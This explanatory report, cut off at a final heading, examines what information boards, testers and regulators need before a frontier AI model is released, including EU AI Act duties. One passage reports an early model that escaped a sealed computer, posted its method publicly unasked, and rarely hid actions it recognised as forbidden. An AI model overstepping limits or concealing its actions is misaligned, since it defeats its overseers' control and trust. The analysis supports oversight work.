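# What information overseers must receive before a frontier AI model is deployed

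## Who oversees a model release, and what there is to tell them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable of its time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, train such models. The company that trains a model, its developer, also decides when it is ready for staff, business partners or the public. Boards of directors, safety committees, government testers and regulators are the overseers of a release, whose task is to check that decision and who do not make it for profit themselves.

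The developer knows far more about the model than any of its overseers. Its staff have trained the model, tested it and often worked with it every day, while an overseer mostly knows what the developer has passed on. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* starts from the premise that the world cannot see inside AI labs. Any arrangement for narrowing this gap has to settle what overseers receive (content), when they receive it (timing) and how it reaches them (channel). A complete file is of little use if it arrives on the morning of the launch, and an early warning doesn't help the board if it reaches only the chief executive.

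### The overseers and their powers

The information an overseer needs depends on whether it can ask further questions, delay or block a release, or punish the developer afterwards.

In principle, a company's board can appoint and dismiss the chief executive, demand test results, and postpone or forbid a launch. But it cannot act on a launch it does not know about. OpenAI did not tell its board beforehand that it was launching ChatGPT in November 2022.

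A safety committee is a body inside or attached to the developer that reviews a model's risks before release. It has only the powers the developer grants it, which may be limited to giving advice. A single official can also do some of this work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company gave only to selected partners, describes a process in which the company's experts write up what a new model can do, colleagues comment, and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" then determines how the model changes the company's assessment of risk.

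Government testers, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, run their own experiments on models. They can make requests and give warnings, but they generally can't stop a release, and they depend on others for access. The Trump administration had asked American developers not to share new models with the British institute before release. It reversed that request in October 2026, according to a Telegraph story relayed by The Straits Times in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

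Regulators can enforce the law, but they can't always block a release. Under California's SB 53, the state's Office of Emergency Services receives developers' reports on serious incidents and on the risks of internal use, and breaches carry civil penalties (*California SB 53*, 2025, in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws). A regulator that can only punish may manage with an accurate record that arrives late, but an overseer that can delay or block a release needs the evidence before the decision is made.

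### What a developer knows before release

The most basic fact is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. Lawmakers use it as a first sign of how powerful a model may be, and California sets its threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 operations. The developer has this number, but outsiders have to estimate it. In December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations, including some that set performance records (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). Without the developer's figures, a regulator may be unable to tell whether the law covers a model.

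Compute and similar measures of training are also only a rough guide to what the finished model can do. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) compared three versions of Claude Sonnet with nearly identical "pretraining loss", a measure of how well a raw model predicts text. Their scores on Anthropic's internal capability index differed, at 130, 133 and 140, because later training can add abilities that pretraining loss does not capture. Kaplan also acknowledged that labs rarely share loss data.

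More direct evidence comes from capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something dangerous, such as breaking into computer networks. Developers run them on several snapshots (saved versions from different points in training) and on a "helpful-only" version not trained to refuse harmful requests. For its automated tests of chemical and biological risk, Anthropic reported the highest score from any snapshot of Mythos Preview. An outsider who can test only the finished product, with its safeguards on, may therefore underestimate what the model can do. An overseer would also need more than scores. Mythos Preview did so well on many of Anthropic's objective tests that the tests no longer measured much, so the company relied on trends and on reports from its own staff, which it called "inherently subjective".

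Developers also know how their models have failed. In one test of an early version of Mythos Preview, a simulated user told the model to escape from a sealed computer and send the researcher a message. The model did both, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. In fewer than 0.001% of interactions during internal testing, early versions took actions that they appeared to recognise as forbidden and then tried to conceal them. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all with early versions. It admitted that it had not been aware of this level of risk when it first let its staff use the model, partly because its automated tests could not imitate long working sessions on networked computers. It therefore could not have given overseers this information on the day internal use began.

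A safeguard is a measure meant to prevent harm from a model, such as refusal training, usage monitoring or restricted access. The same model can be released with different safeguards. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that both use the same underlying model, with some safeguards lifted for the smaller group. Overseers therefore need to know which safeguards a release has, as well as which model it uses. They also need to know how hard anyone has tried to break those safeguards. David Rein of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About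 Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites this as a reason to allow outside scrutiny.

The remaining items are harder to put in a table of results. One is the security of the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's monitoring, and any description of the defences detailed enough to check would also help the thief. Another is staff dissent. An overseer will learn that an engineer thought the tests were rushed only if the engineer speaks up or the company passes the objection on. The European Union's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, expects companies to let staff challenge risk decisions and not to retaliate against those who go to the authorities, according to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University. Finally, the developer knows when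 it plans to launch the model, who will get it, and with which safeguards.

An outsider working alone could learn roughly the following.

| What the developer knows | What an outsider can learn before any outside release | What an outsider can learn after public release |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | A rough estimate at best | A better estimate |
| Results of capability evaluations | Almost nothing | A good deal, by testing the public version |
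| Failures found in testing | Almost nothing | Those that recur in public use |
| State of the safeguards | Almost nothing | Weaknesses that users and researchers find |
| Security of the weights | Very little | Very little, unless a theft comes to light |
| Staff dissent | Only what staff disclose | Only what staff disclose |
| Launch plans | Leaks and rumours | The launch itself |

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains why the middle column is nearly empty. A product on the market generates user reports, press coverage and scrutiny from researchers and competitors regardless of what its maker discloses, but a model used only inside the company generates none of these. Regulators therefore face a circular problem in which "oversight requires information that only oversight could compel".

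A duty to report is only a partial solution, because an overseer without access to the model cannot easily check the report. Charnock and colleagues concede that a developer could understate its risks, but they think the incentive to do so is weak, since written claims leave a record that others can later hold against the company. The prospect of punishment could plausibly have this effect, but it is less help to an overseer who must act before release, because any understatement may be discovered only after the model is out.

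### Documents and routes

Two kinds of document come up often, safety frameworks and system cards. A safety framework is a developer's written policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve companies and identifies common elements such as capability thresholds, security measures for model weights, safeguards for release, and conditions for halting a release. A system card, also called a model card, is a public document that describes one model's tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic published the system card for Mythos Preview, which is more than 240 pages long, on the day it announced the model.

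Public documents leave things out, sometimes for good reasons. Details of training methods or monitoring can help competitors or people who want to evade the monitoring. Companies that sign the EU Code therefore write a separate safety and security report on each model, called the Model Report, and send it to the EU's AI Office in confidence. CSET regrets that the public will see so little of this, because companies need only publish summaries, and only under limited conditions.

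METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much the channel matters. Anthropic gave METR extensive access so that it could judge how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. A government official reading the published version therefore cannot weigh that evidence and has to rely on the judgment of METR's reviewers, who could.

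Some reporting routes stay inside the company. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes an in-house audit team under a chief audit executive, with different levels of access to sensitive material. The team could examine the model itself, which gives the most direct view of dangerous capabilities, or the company's controls, which gives a broader and more lasting view.

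### The stages of deployment

Deployment means making a model available for use, and it usually happens in stages. Internal deployment is use by the developer's staff and systems, before an outside release or without one. A partner release gives the model to selected outside organisations. A public release makes it available to customers in general. Some developers skip a stage or run two at once, as Anthropic did when it launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the same day.

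The phrase "before deployment" is therefore ambiguous. An overseer with a right to information before Mythos Preview was deployed might have been able to claim it in February 2026, in April, or never, depending on what counted as deployment. Anthropic held the model back from general staff use for a 24-hour review, during which a team ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. Wide internal use of an early version began on 24 February. The partner release followed six weeks later, on 7 April, though some outside pilot users had already tried early versions. Anthropic did not plan a general release of Mythos Preview.

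Definitions of deployment differ across the literature and the law. Apollo Research (2025), a safety research organisation, defines internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. Charnock and colleagues find this too narrow, because a company may use a model for sensitive internal work, such as writing training code, while also selling it to customers. They instead define internally deployed models by the work the models do. California's statute defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, excluding access given mainly for evaluation. Separate provisions of the statute cover staff use, which falls outside this definition.

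A model can cause harm while it is still in internal use. Staff may use versions with fewer safeguards, and may connect them to the company's code and training systems. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that tests timed for a public release do not catch a model that misbehaves during training or internal use. The severe incidents with Mythos Preview support this, since most came from early versions inside Anthropic.

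### Notice, early access and approval

Overseers can be involved before a release in three ways. They may receive notice, which means the developer tells them a release is planned but does not need their consent. They may get early access, which lets them use and test the model before release and check the developer's account against their own results. They may also have the power of approval, which means the developer may not release the model until they consent.

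When an overseer is slow, short of staff or undecided, a developer that only has to give notice or early access still launches on schedule, while one that needs approval has to wait. Because the delay hurts the developer, requiring approval gives it a strong reason to supply whatever information the overseer still lacks. But it also lets a badly staffed agency hold up a harmless product.

US practice in 2026 shows that voluntary review can be hard to distinguish from government approval. In June a presidential order set up a voluntary arrangement under which developers could give the government early access for up to 30 days, but officials had no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). By July the White House was dictating which companies could use the newest models, two people familiar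 with the matter told CNBC, whose report ChinaTechNews carried as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve releases. But if a developer needs the government's agreement on who may have its model, the arrangement is partway to an approval system.

### An example release

Some rules use the same words for different events, which makes them hard to compare without a fixed set of dates. The timeline below is invented, but its events happen in an order similar to that of real releases.

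| Day | Event in the example release |
|---|---|
| 0 | Training ends |
| 5 | Internal use starts |
| 40 | Partner preview starts |
| 70 | Public release |

Suppose a rule entitles an overseer to the developer's test results 30 days before deployment. If deployment means public release, the results are due on day 40, the day partners get the model. If it means the partner preview, they are due on day 10. If it means internal use, they are due 25 days before training ends, when there is no finished model to test.

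The available evidence also differs between those dates. Before day 0, the developer has the compute figures, tests of unfinished snapshots and a forecast. By day 10, it can have automated test results for the finished model and five days of staff experience. Slower studies, such as trials of how much the model helps people plan a biological attack, may still be running or may have used an earlier snapshot, as they did for Mythos Preview. By day 40, the developer also has five weeks of experience with internal use, including anything that went wrong. An overseer who waits until then will know the most about the model, but can no longer prevent anything that went wrong inside the company and must act that same day to stop the partners from getting the model.

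## What argument and expert opinion say overseers need

Punishing developers only after a launch goes wrong works badly when the company that wants to launch also holds the evidence, and when some of the damage is permanent. This approach does avoid delaying harmless models, and nobody has to predict what a new model might do.

A launch brings the developer customers and revenue, while much of the harm from a bad one falls on other people. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, describes such harms as "currently borne by the public". This imbalance can affect decisions even when everyone at the company is honest, because an ambiguous test result looks more reassuring to people who plan to launch the following week. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, think outsiders are right to distrust companies that check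 their own work, because the practice has a mixed record in other industries.

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it or tighten its safeguards, but this isn't possible once the weights are published, because anyone may keep a copy. Even a quick withdrawal doesn't undo what people have already done with the model. A regulator can fine the developer afterwards, and the prospect of a fine may make developers more careful. But a company can't pay more than it owns, so this deterrent is weakest for the largest disasters.

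### What a review is worth

Reviewing a model before release takes time, and the delay causes some loss. An invented example shows how much depends on the quality of the review. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model still has a serious flaw after the developer's own tests. Releasing the flawed model would lose 1,000 units. A review has a 60% chance of finding the flaw, and the delay would lose 10 units.

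Without a review, the expected loss is 5% of 1,000, or 50. The review prevents 60% of that loss, or 30, and costs 10, for a net gain of 20. If the overseer receives so little information that its chance of finding the flaw drops to 10%, the review prevents an expected loss of only 5 and still costs 10, so it would be better to skip it. The review breaks even at a 20% chance of detection.

The example assumes that the developer fixes any flaw the review finds at no extra cost, that a missed flaw always causes the full loss, and that the reviewer never raises a false alarm. Changing one number at a time gives the following results.

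| Change to the example | Expected saving | Net gain after the cost of delay |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 30 | 20 |
| Detection falls to 10% | 5 | −5 |
| Chance of a flaw is 1% | 6 | −4 |
| Withdrawing the model after release would halve the loss | 15 | 5 |
| Fixing a flaw costs 200 | 24 | 14 |

The 1% case makes it harder to argue for an in-depth review of every release. A minor update may not justify the delay, so an overseer first needs some easy-to-obtain information to decide which releases deserve a closer look.

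The example also adds up costs and benefits regardless of who they fall on. Suppose the developer would suffer only a tenth of the loss, 100. The review would then save the developer 3 and cost it 10, so it would refuse a review that leaves society as a whole 20 better off. This is a reason not to leave the choice to the developer, even one that calculates honestly.

### Reports to governments, rivals and outside experts

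*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) contains the most detailed general proposal for reporting. Kolt did the work at Google DeepMind, and two co-authors were on its staff, so the proposal partly reflects what people inside a developer thought feasible.

It sorts information into three groups. Only governments would receive details of development and deployment, including the computing power, data and methods behind current and upcoming training runs, and the uses the developer expects. Governments, other developers and independent experts would receive information on risks and harms, including test results, accidents, near misses and any evidence of dangerous capabilities. They would also receive information on mitigations, such as safeguards and security standards, including cases in which the company's own procedures failed or it did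 not follow them.

In the proposal's biology examples, a developer would report its test results along with how many people took part, what skills they had, and how they adapted the model to bring out its abilities. An overseer needs these details to interpret a reassuring result. A model's failure to help plan a biological attack is weak evidence that it can't if the testers lacked expertise and spent only an afternoon trying.

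Such reports could leak trade secrets to competitors or dangerous details to criminals. To protect trade secrets, Kolt and colleagues would vary what each recipient sees. A rival could read about an accident without learning the model's architecture or training methods, and would see other companies' reports only if it contributed its own. But they admit that safety information can also be commercially sensitive. For example, a technique for making a model follow instructions safely may also make it a better product.

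Tiered disclosure is less effective at protecting dangerous details. The findings that would most help a biosecurity expert judge a model might also help an attacker, and each additional recipient increases the risk of a leak. Kolt and colleagues would therefore require recipients to have strong information security, and they suggest sending some findings only to specialist agencies. They acknowledge that governments would have to build much of this capacity.

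The proposal leaves open whether reports should be due a fixed number of days before release or when a model reaches some level of capability or risk, and notes that such a level may be harder to define. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024) develops the second option using "precursory capabilities", simpler skills that a model needs before it can do something more dangerous. In its example, emptying a bank vault requires several such skills. If developers agreed on the sequence of skills leading to a serious cyberattack, they could time their reports by how far a model had progressed through it. This could warn overseers well before a launch if the sequence is right, but a model that reached the same result by another route might not trigger a report.

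Charnock and colleagues, who deal with models in internal use, combine a calendar with a trigger. Developers would report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of internal models changed significantly. The public would get a summary, while regulators and trusted outside reviewers would get the details. If companies won't report everything, the authors would give priority to the following:

- how internal models' capabilities differ from those of public ones
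- what safety measures apply to internal models
- which worrying behaviours the company watches for, and how it plans to respond
- what share of changes to its training systems a human expert reviews, and how

The events that trigger a report matter more than the regular reporting schedule. In the example release, a developer that filed a routine report on day 0 would not owe another until day 90, 20 days after the public launch. Overseers would learn about the model in time only through the duty to report significant changes, and the developer would decide what counted as significant. Charnock and colleagues recognize this weakness and call for more concrete triggers. They would also require developers to report new uses of internal models on sensitive tasks, even if the developer thought an earlier risk assessment covered those uses.

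Informing overseers from internal use onward makes sense if the aim is to influence decisions before they are made. Kwon and Casper describe internal deployment as "upstream" of outside release, because companies use their strongest models to build the next ones. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) recommends a legal duty to inform selected people inside and outside the company. Such a duty would give a board or regulator a chance to object before a model is used to build its successors.

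### Safety cases

To judge whether a model is safe enough to release, overseers need test results and an explanation of why those results support that conclusion. A safety case provides the explanation. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines it as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a particular use of a system is safe enough. Regulators of nuclear power and other hazardous industries already use safety cases.

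A safety case has four parts. The scope describes the model, its safeguards and who will have access. The objective defines "safe enough", for example as less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The argument breaks that objective into smaller claims, and the evidence supports each of them. The system is presumed unsafe until the developer shows otherwise.

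Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for a model that anyone with a free account could use. The argument is that the model is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, even if someone tried to use it for that. The developer would have to show that it had looked for the right dangerous abilities, set its limits in the right places and tested the model properly. It would also have to allow for improvements users might make to the model over the following year, and write a new safety case once improvements exceeded that allowance.

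The developer's team would write the document, an internal or external reviewer would check it, and the board or regulator would receive it before deciding on deployment. The team would start work during training and update the document after release as new evidence came in. If the rule covered internal use, the reviewer in the example release would need a draft before training ended, because staff start using the model only five days after training ends.

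An explicit argument could make a reviewer more likely to detect a problem, because the reviewer can look for the weakest step. A board member who can't judge a biology experiment can still ask why passing it implies that the public is safe. Most practitioners consider safety cases effective, but there is little empirical evidence that they work, as Buhl and colleagues acknowledge. Critics of their use in other fields say that they can create false confidence, because it is hard to write a good case or spot a bad one.

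Buhl and colleagues expected that as models improved, developers would no longer be able to argue that their models were too weak to do serious harm. Developers would then have to show that their safeguards hold or that the model can be trusted not to use its abilities harmfully, and in 2024 there were no well-established methods for showing either. In 2026 Anthropic reported a significant leap in cyber capabilities for its Mythos model. At least for cyberattacks, it would no longer be believable that such a model is too weak to do serious harm, so an overseer would need evidence about its safeguards.

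Length is another problem. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that safety cases can become long documents that analyse a whole system and its components. An overseer could be overwhelmed by one, or read only the conclusion. The usual solution is a short summary backed by the full file. This helps, but the developer normally writes the summary and may leave out what the overseer most needs to see. The overseer should therefore be able to open any part of the file, and have staff who can check some of it. Buhl and colleagues suggest that reviewers verify selected evidence, for instance by repeating a few of the developer's tests.

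### Audits

Brundage and colleagues go further and propose that outside auditors inspect the company as well as the model. Auditors would see internal risk assessments, decision records, incident reports and versions of the model without safeguards, and could interview staff. Boards, executives and in some cases regulators would receive the full report, while the public would get a summary or redacted version. Many of the authors work for organisations that evaluate, audit or insure AI systems and might benefit from such a scheme, though they are frank about what audits miss.

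They distinguish four levels of assurance. The costs below are their own loose estimates.

| Level | Length | Cost | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Usually a few weeks | $300,000 to $600,000 | Dangerous abilities that appear in standard tests; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out; anything the company hides |
| 2 | Several months | $1 million or more | Careless safety work; selective reporting of good test results | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; secret training runs |
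| 3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| 4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The paper recommends level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. It describes the top two levels as not yet feasible in January 2026. A company could therefore probably still deceive its overseers, even under the most thorough audit then available.

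Time is also a constraint. In the example release, a three-week level 1 audit could fit between the start of internal use on day 5 and the partner preview on day 40, but a level 2 audit that began only once the model was finished might not end before the public launch on day 70. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors study the company's security and decision-making well before a launch, because these change slowly, and leave only the tests of the new model for the last few weeks. The audit report would state the conditions under which its findings held, and the findings would lapse if the model or its safeguards changed in ways that mattered.

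To limit leaks, auditors could work on company premises, use monitored computers or divide the most sensitive material among separate teams. Companies already use such methods when they let a potential buyer examine confidential records. Technical alternatives are less mature. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tried a system that keeps the developer's model secret from the tester and the tester's questions secret from the developer, but only on small models that were not in commercial use.

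### Candour, rivals and capture

Developers may not be candid even when their reports are kept confidential, because a frank report that a model might help hackers could become evidence in a lawsuit after an attack. Kolt and colleagues worry that a duty to disclose safety tests would lead some developers to test less rigorously. Charnock and colleagues have a similar concern about publishing details of internal governance, because having to reveal unflattering findings gives a company a reason not to look for them.

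Kolt and colleagues suggest a safe harbour, a legal rule that would protect companies from liability arising from their reports. Charnock and colleagues think written reports deter lying, but a broad safe harbour would weaken that deterrent. A narrower one might protect a developer that reports a problem promptly and honestly, but not one that conceals or ignores it. Even with this protection, company lawyers might advise staff to write as little as possible.

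Another objection is that a careful developer that waits for a review may lose customers to a less careful one, and the public may end up using the worse model. A rule that applies to every competitor removes much of this disadvantage. For voluntary schemes, Kolt and colleagues suggest that developers pay a deposit and get it back gradually as they take part in good faith. Neither approach helps against a rival it doesn't cover, perhaps one in another country. In the worked example, losing customers to such a rival would add to the harm from delay. If that harm rose from 10 to 30, even a review with a 60% chance of finding the flaw would only break even.

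The overseer may also grow too close to the industry. Deciding whether a safety case is good enough takes judgement, so an overseer could favour some companies. Buhl and colleagues also warn that a regulator may come to depend on companies for its expertise. Auditors paid by their clients have a more direct conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between audit work and the industry. From level 3 upwards, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit.

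Confidentiality makes regulatory capture harder to detect. If only the regulator can read a safety case, nobody else can tell whether it approved a weak one. Regulators could publish their reasons or submit to audits themselves, as Buhl and colleagues suggest, but published reasons will often have to omit the decisive evidence. A second official body with access to the full file would probably be a better check. Brundage and colleagues propose similar oversight for private auditors, by an organisation that sets their standards and can withdraw their accreditation.

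### What experts say when asked

In spring 2023, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked 92 specialists what leading AI companies should do (*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, 2023). Of the 51 who replied (55.4%), 25 worked at those companies. Support was very high for most of the 50 proposed practices, but lower for telling a government about a release.

| Practice | Share who somewhat or strongly agreed |
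|---|---|
| Assess risks before deployment | 98% of 51 |
| Commission an outside audit of the model before deployment | 98% of 51 |
| Publish results of internal risk assessments, with exceptions for sensitive material | 86.5% of 37 |
| Treat internal deployment much like external deployment | 77.8% of 36 |
| Notify an appropriate state body before deployment | 72.5% of 51 |
| Notify other AI companies before deployment | 42.1% of 38 |

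Respondents supported hiring an auditor to test a model more strongly than notifying a government about the model in advance, although an audit demands far more of the developer. Company staff were the least enthusiastic about notifying a government, averaging 0.55 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with 1.45 for academics and 1.0 for people from civil society. With such small groups, the difference was not statistically significant. The question also didn't specify which state body would be appropriate, so some respondents may have supported the principle but doubted that a suitable agency existed.

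Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, surveyed a broader group that included specialists in infrastructure, elections and weapons. They approached 303 experts and 76 (25%) replied, only 7.9% of them from industry. The experts rated 27 measures against four kinds of risk. Depending on the risk, 62% to 87% agreed that outside audits before deployment would reduce it effectively. The figures were 70% to 86% for risk assessments before deployment, and 70% to 91% for reporting incidents and sharing security information.

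These results are weaker evidence about practice than they seem. Uuk and colleagues told respondents to assume the conditions most in doubt: that each measure was a legal requirement, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw it. In terms of the worked example, the experts judged a review that already had a high chance of detection. Schuett and colleagues kept their statements abstract, which they think probably raised agreement, and did not say when companies should adopt the practices. Respondents could support both thorough audits and quick releases without having to weigh one against the other.

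Newer surveys address other parts of the problem. Experts surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* judged that several risks would still have at least a 10% chance of becoming catastrophic after practical countermeasures. This supports the view that the stakes are high, but a regulator can't use it to decide which documents to ask for.

*Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 400 people, conducted between October 2025 and April 2026. Of these, 56 worked on AI policy or advised on it. This policy group attached more importance to independent audits and information about training data than users or builders of AI tools did. Only 68% of the group knew of system cards or had used them. The researchers recruited the group mainly through personal contacts and asked about AI tools in general, so the results may not hold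 for officials who review frontier models.

Their survey also suggests that the information people find useful depends on the decision they face. When builders chose a model for a product, 77% put at least one item such as audits or training data among their three most useful kinds of information, compared with 56% for a simple everyday task. The policy group's priorities barely changed between its two tasks, perhaps because both involved judging a chatbot's answer. Neither task resembled a regulator's job before a release. A more useful survey would give officials a real file from a developer and a deadline, and ask what else they needed to know.

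## What European Union law requires

The EU's AI Office receives files from developers, though not always before a launch. The Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The Act sets out the basic duties, but most of the detail about what developers send, and when, is in the Code of Practice, which they can choose not to sign.

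### The threshold and the first notice

The heaviest duties apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which match or exceed the most advanced models and could do harm on a scale that affects the whole EU market. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10^25 operations.

The European threshold is a tenth of California's, so most of Anthropic's 2026 models may well exceed it even though they fall below California's. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the European threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts.

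Under the official text of *Article 52*, published by the European Commission, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will meet it. *Recital 112*, an explanatory note to the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, justifies the second trigger on the grounds that training takes considerable planning and developers allocate computing power in advance. A developer may therefore have to give notice before training begins.

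The notice only has to show that the model meets the threshold, which in practice means giving a compute figure or forecast. The developer may also argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, and the Commission then accepts or rejects the argument. Article 52 doesn't require a launch date, a list of intended users or any test results, and the developer can continue training without waiting for a reply. If a developer fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model on its own initiative, but only if it learns that the model exists.

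### Duties in the Act itself

Every developer of a general-purpose model on the EU market must keep technical documentation that covers how the model was trained and tested and how it performed. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires developers to give this documentation to the AI Office only "upon request". Developers of open-source models can be exempt from this duty, unless the model poses systemic risk.

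Systemic-risk models bring four further duties, which are in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, a non-profit's copy of the legal text. The developer must:

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including attempts to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model and the computers it runs on against theft and misuse

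Only the third of these duties requires developers to send information to the AI Office without being asked. Neither article sets a deadline before release for giving the Office a risk assessment. Under their wording alone, a developer could notify the Commission early, do all the required testing, and launch the model without sending the Office any test results, unless the Office asked for them.

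It is also unclear how far the duties apply before a model goes on the market. The Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before that point, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, notes. But in its FAQ, the Commission interprets "placing on the market" broadly, to include making a model available in the EU for the first time by any route, and using it in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others or that affect the rights of people in the EU. The Act's explanatory notes exempt purely internal uses that do neither, but the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) cites a passage that denies this exemption to systemic-risk models.

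If a developer's staff use a new model to write code for its next product, the developer could call this development work, but the Commission could call it a process essential to a product that Europeans buy. The Commission's guidelines don't bind the courts, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the matter.

### The Code of Practice and the safety framework

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* fills in much of what the Act leaves open. Its Safety and Security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, contains ten commitments, each with more detailed measures. These commitments apply only to systemic-risk models.

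A signatory must first write a safety framework. The framework must define risk tiers, including at least one higher than any the model has reached, and describe the safeguards each tier requires. It must also estimate when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far, and explain whether governments or other outsiders have any influence on decisions to proceed. The estimates may be the most useful part for an overseer, because they can provide months of warning before a dangerous model exists.

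The company must confirm the framework within four weeks after notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. Confirming it means obtaining any internal approvals the company's procedures require. The company then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy, so a company that uses all the time allowed will deliver its framework about a week before launch.

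A framework can't tell the Office whether a particular model passed its tests. The Code leaves that to the Model Report.

### What the Model Report contains

The Model Report covers most of what the developer knows about a model before release.

| What the developer knows | What a signatory gives the AI Office | When |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Enough to show that the model meets the threshold; further details in the technical documentation | Within two weeks; further details on request |
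| Results of capability evaluations | All results relevant to systemic risk, how the tests worked, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each | By the time the model goes on the market |
| Failures found in testing | Results as above, plus any test runs that shaped the company's view of a risk; separate reports on serious incidents | By market launch; incidents within days |
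| State of the safeguards | All safety measures and their limitations | By market launch |
| Security of the weights | Which attackers the company is defending against, its measures, and any available outside reviews | By market launch |
| Staff dissent | Nothing specific | No date |
| Launch plans | Which versions the company will release or use, and how they differ | By market launch |

The random samples are a simple but valuable safeguard because a developer that draws them honestly can't pick only flattering examples, as it could in a summary. The Office can ask for a larger sample if five are too few. The developer must also compare the risks of the model with its safeguards on against those of a model whose abilities testers have brought out as fully as possible. This comparison addresses the problem that a finished product may look weaker than the model underneath.

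In a section on its reasons for proceeding, the company explains why it considers the risks acceptable, how much margin for error it allowed, and what would make its justification fail. It also describes how it decided to go ahead and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision. This section resembles the safety case that Buhl and colleagues propose, although the Code doesn't require the same step-by-step structure.

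The developer must attach available reports from independent evaluators and security reviewers. If it used no outside evaluator for its model tests, it must explain why it qualified for an exception. Outside reports could give the Office evidence that the developer didn't write, but the developer has to attach them only as far as existing confidentiality agreements allow. A developer could sign a restrictive contract with an evaluator and later cite it as a reason to leave out the full report. The Code partly guards against this by letting evaluators tell the Office directly what access and resources they had, which at least shows how thorough their tests could have been.

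The report also describes how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI systems, and how future versions may differ. It includes anything that changes the wider picture of risk, such as a new training method or a model whose written reasoning has become harder for people to follow.

### Deadlines, delays and updates

A signatory must give the AI Office the Model Report "by the time they place a model on the market", so delivery on launch day is enough. The signatory may redact the report only where national security law requires it. This exception could matter for American developers whose models interest the US government.

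The company can also deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the Office considers it to be acting in good faith. In the meantime, it must supply an interim report containing its reasons for proceeding and any changes to the wider picture of risk. The interim report can leave out the test results, the description of the safeguards and the outside evaluators' reports, so the Office may lack the evidence it needs to check the company's reasoning until up to three weeks after launch.

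After launch, the company must update the report if something seriously undermines the report's justification. If it deliberately changes the model, it must finish the new risk assessment and the updated report before offering the changed version. It must give the Office the update within five business days after the update is confirmed, unless it uses the permitted delay. For its most capable models, the company must also provide an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions.

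Incident reports have much shorter deadlines. Samwald and colleagues allow two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Each period starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement. These reports can contain more than a public account would, since they cover the chain of events and, eventually, the root cause and any related near misses.

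### What the company's own board receives

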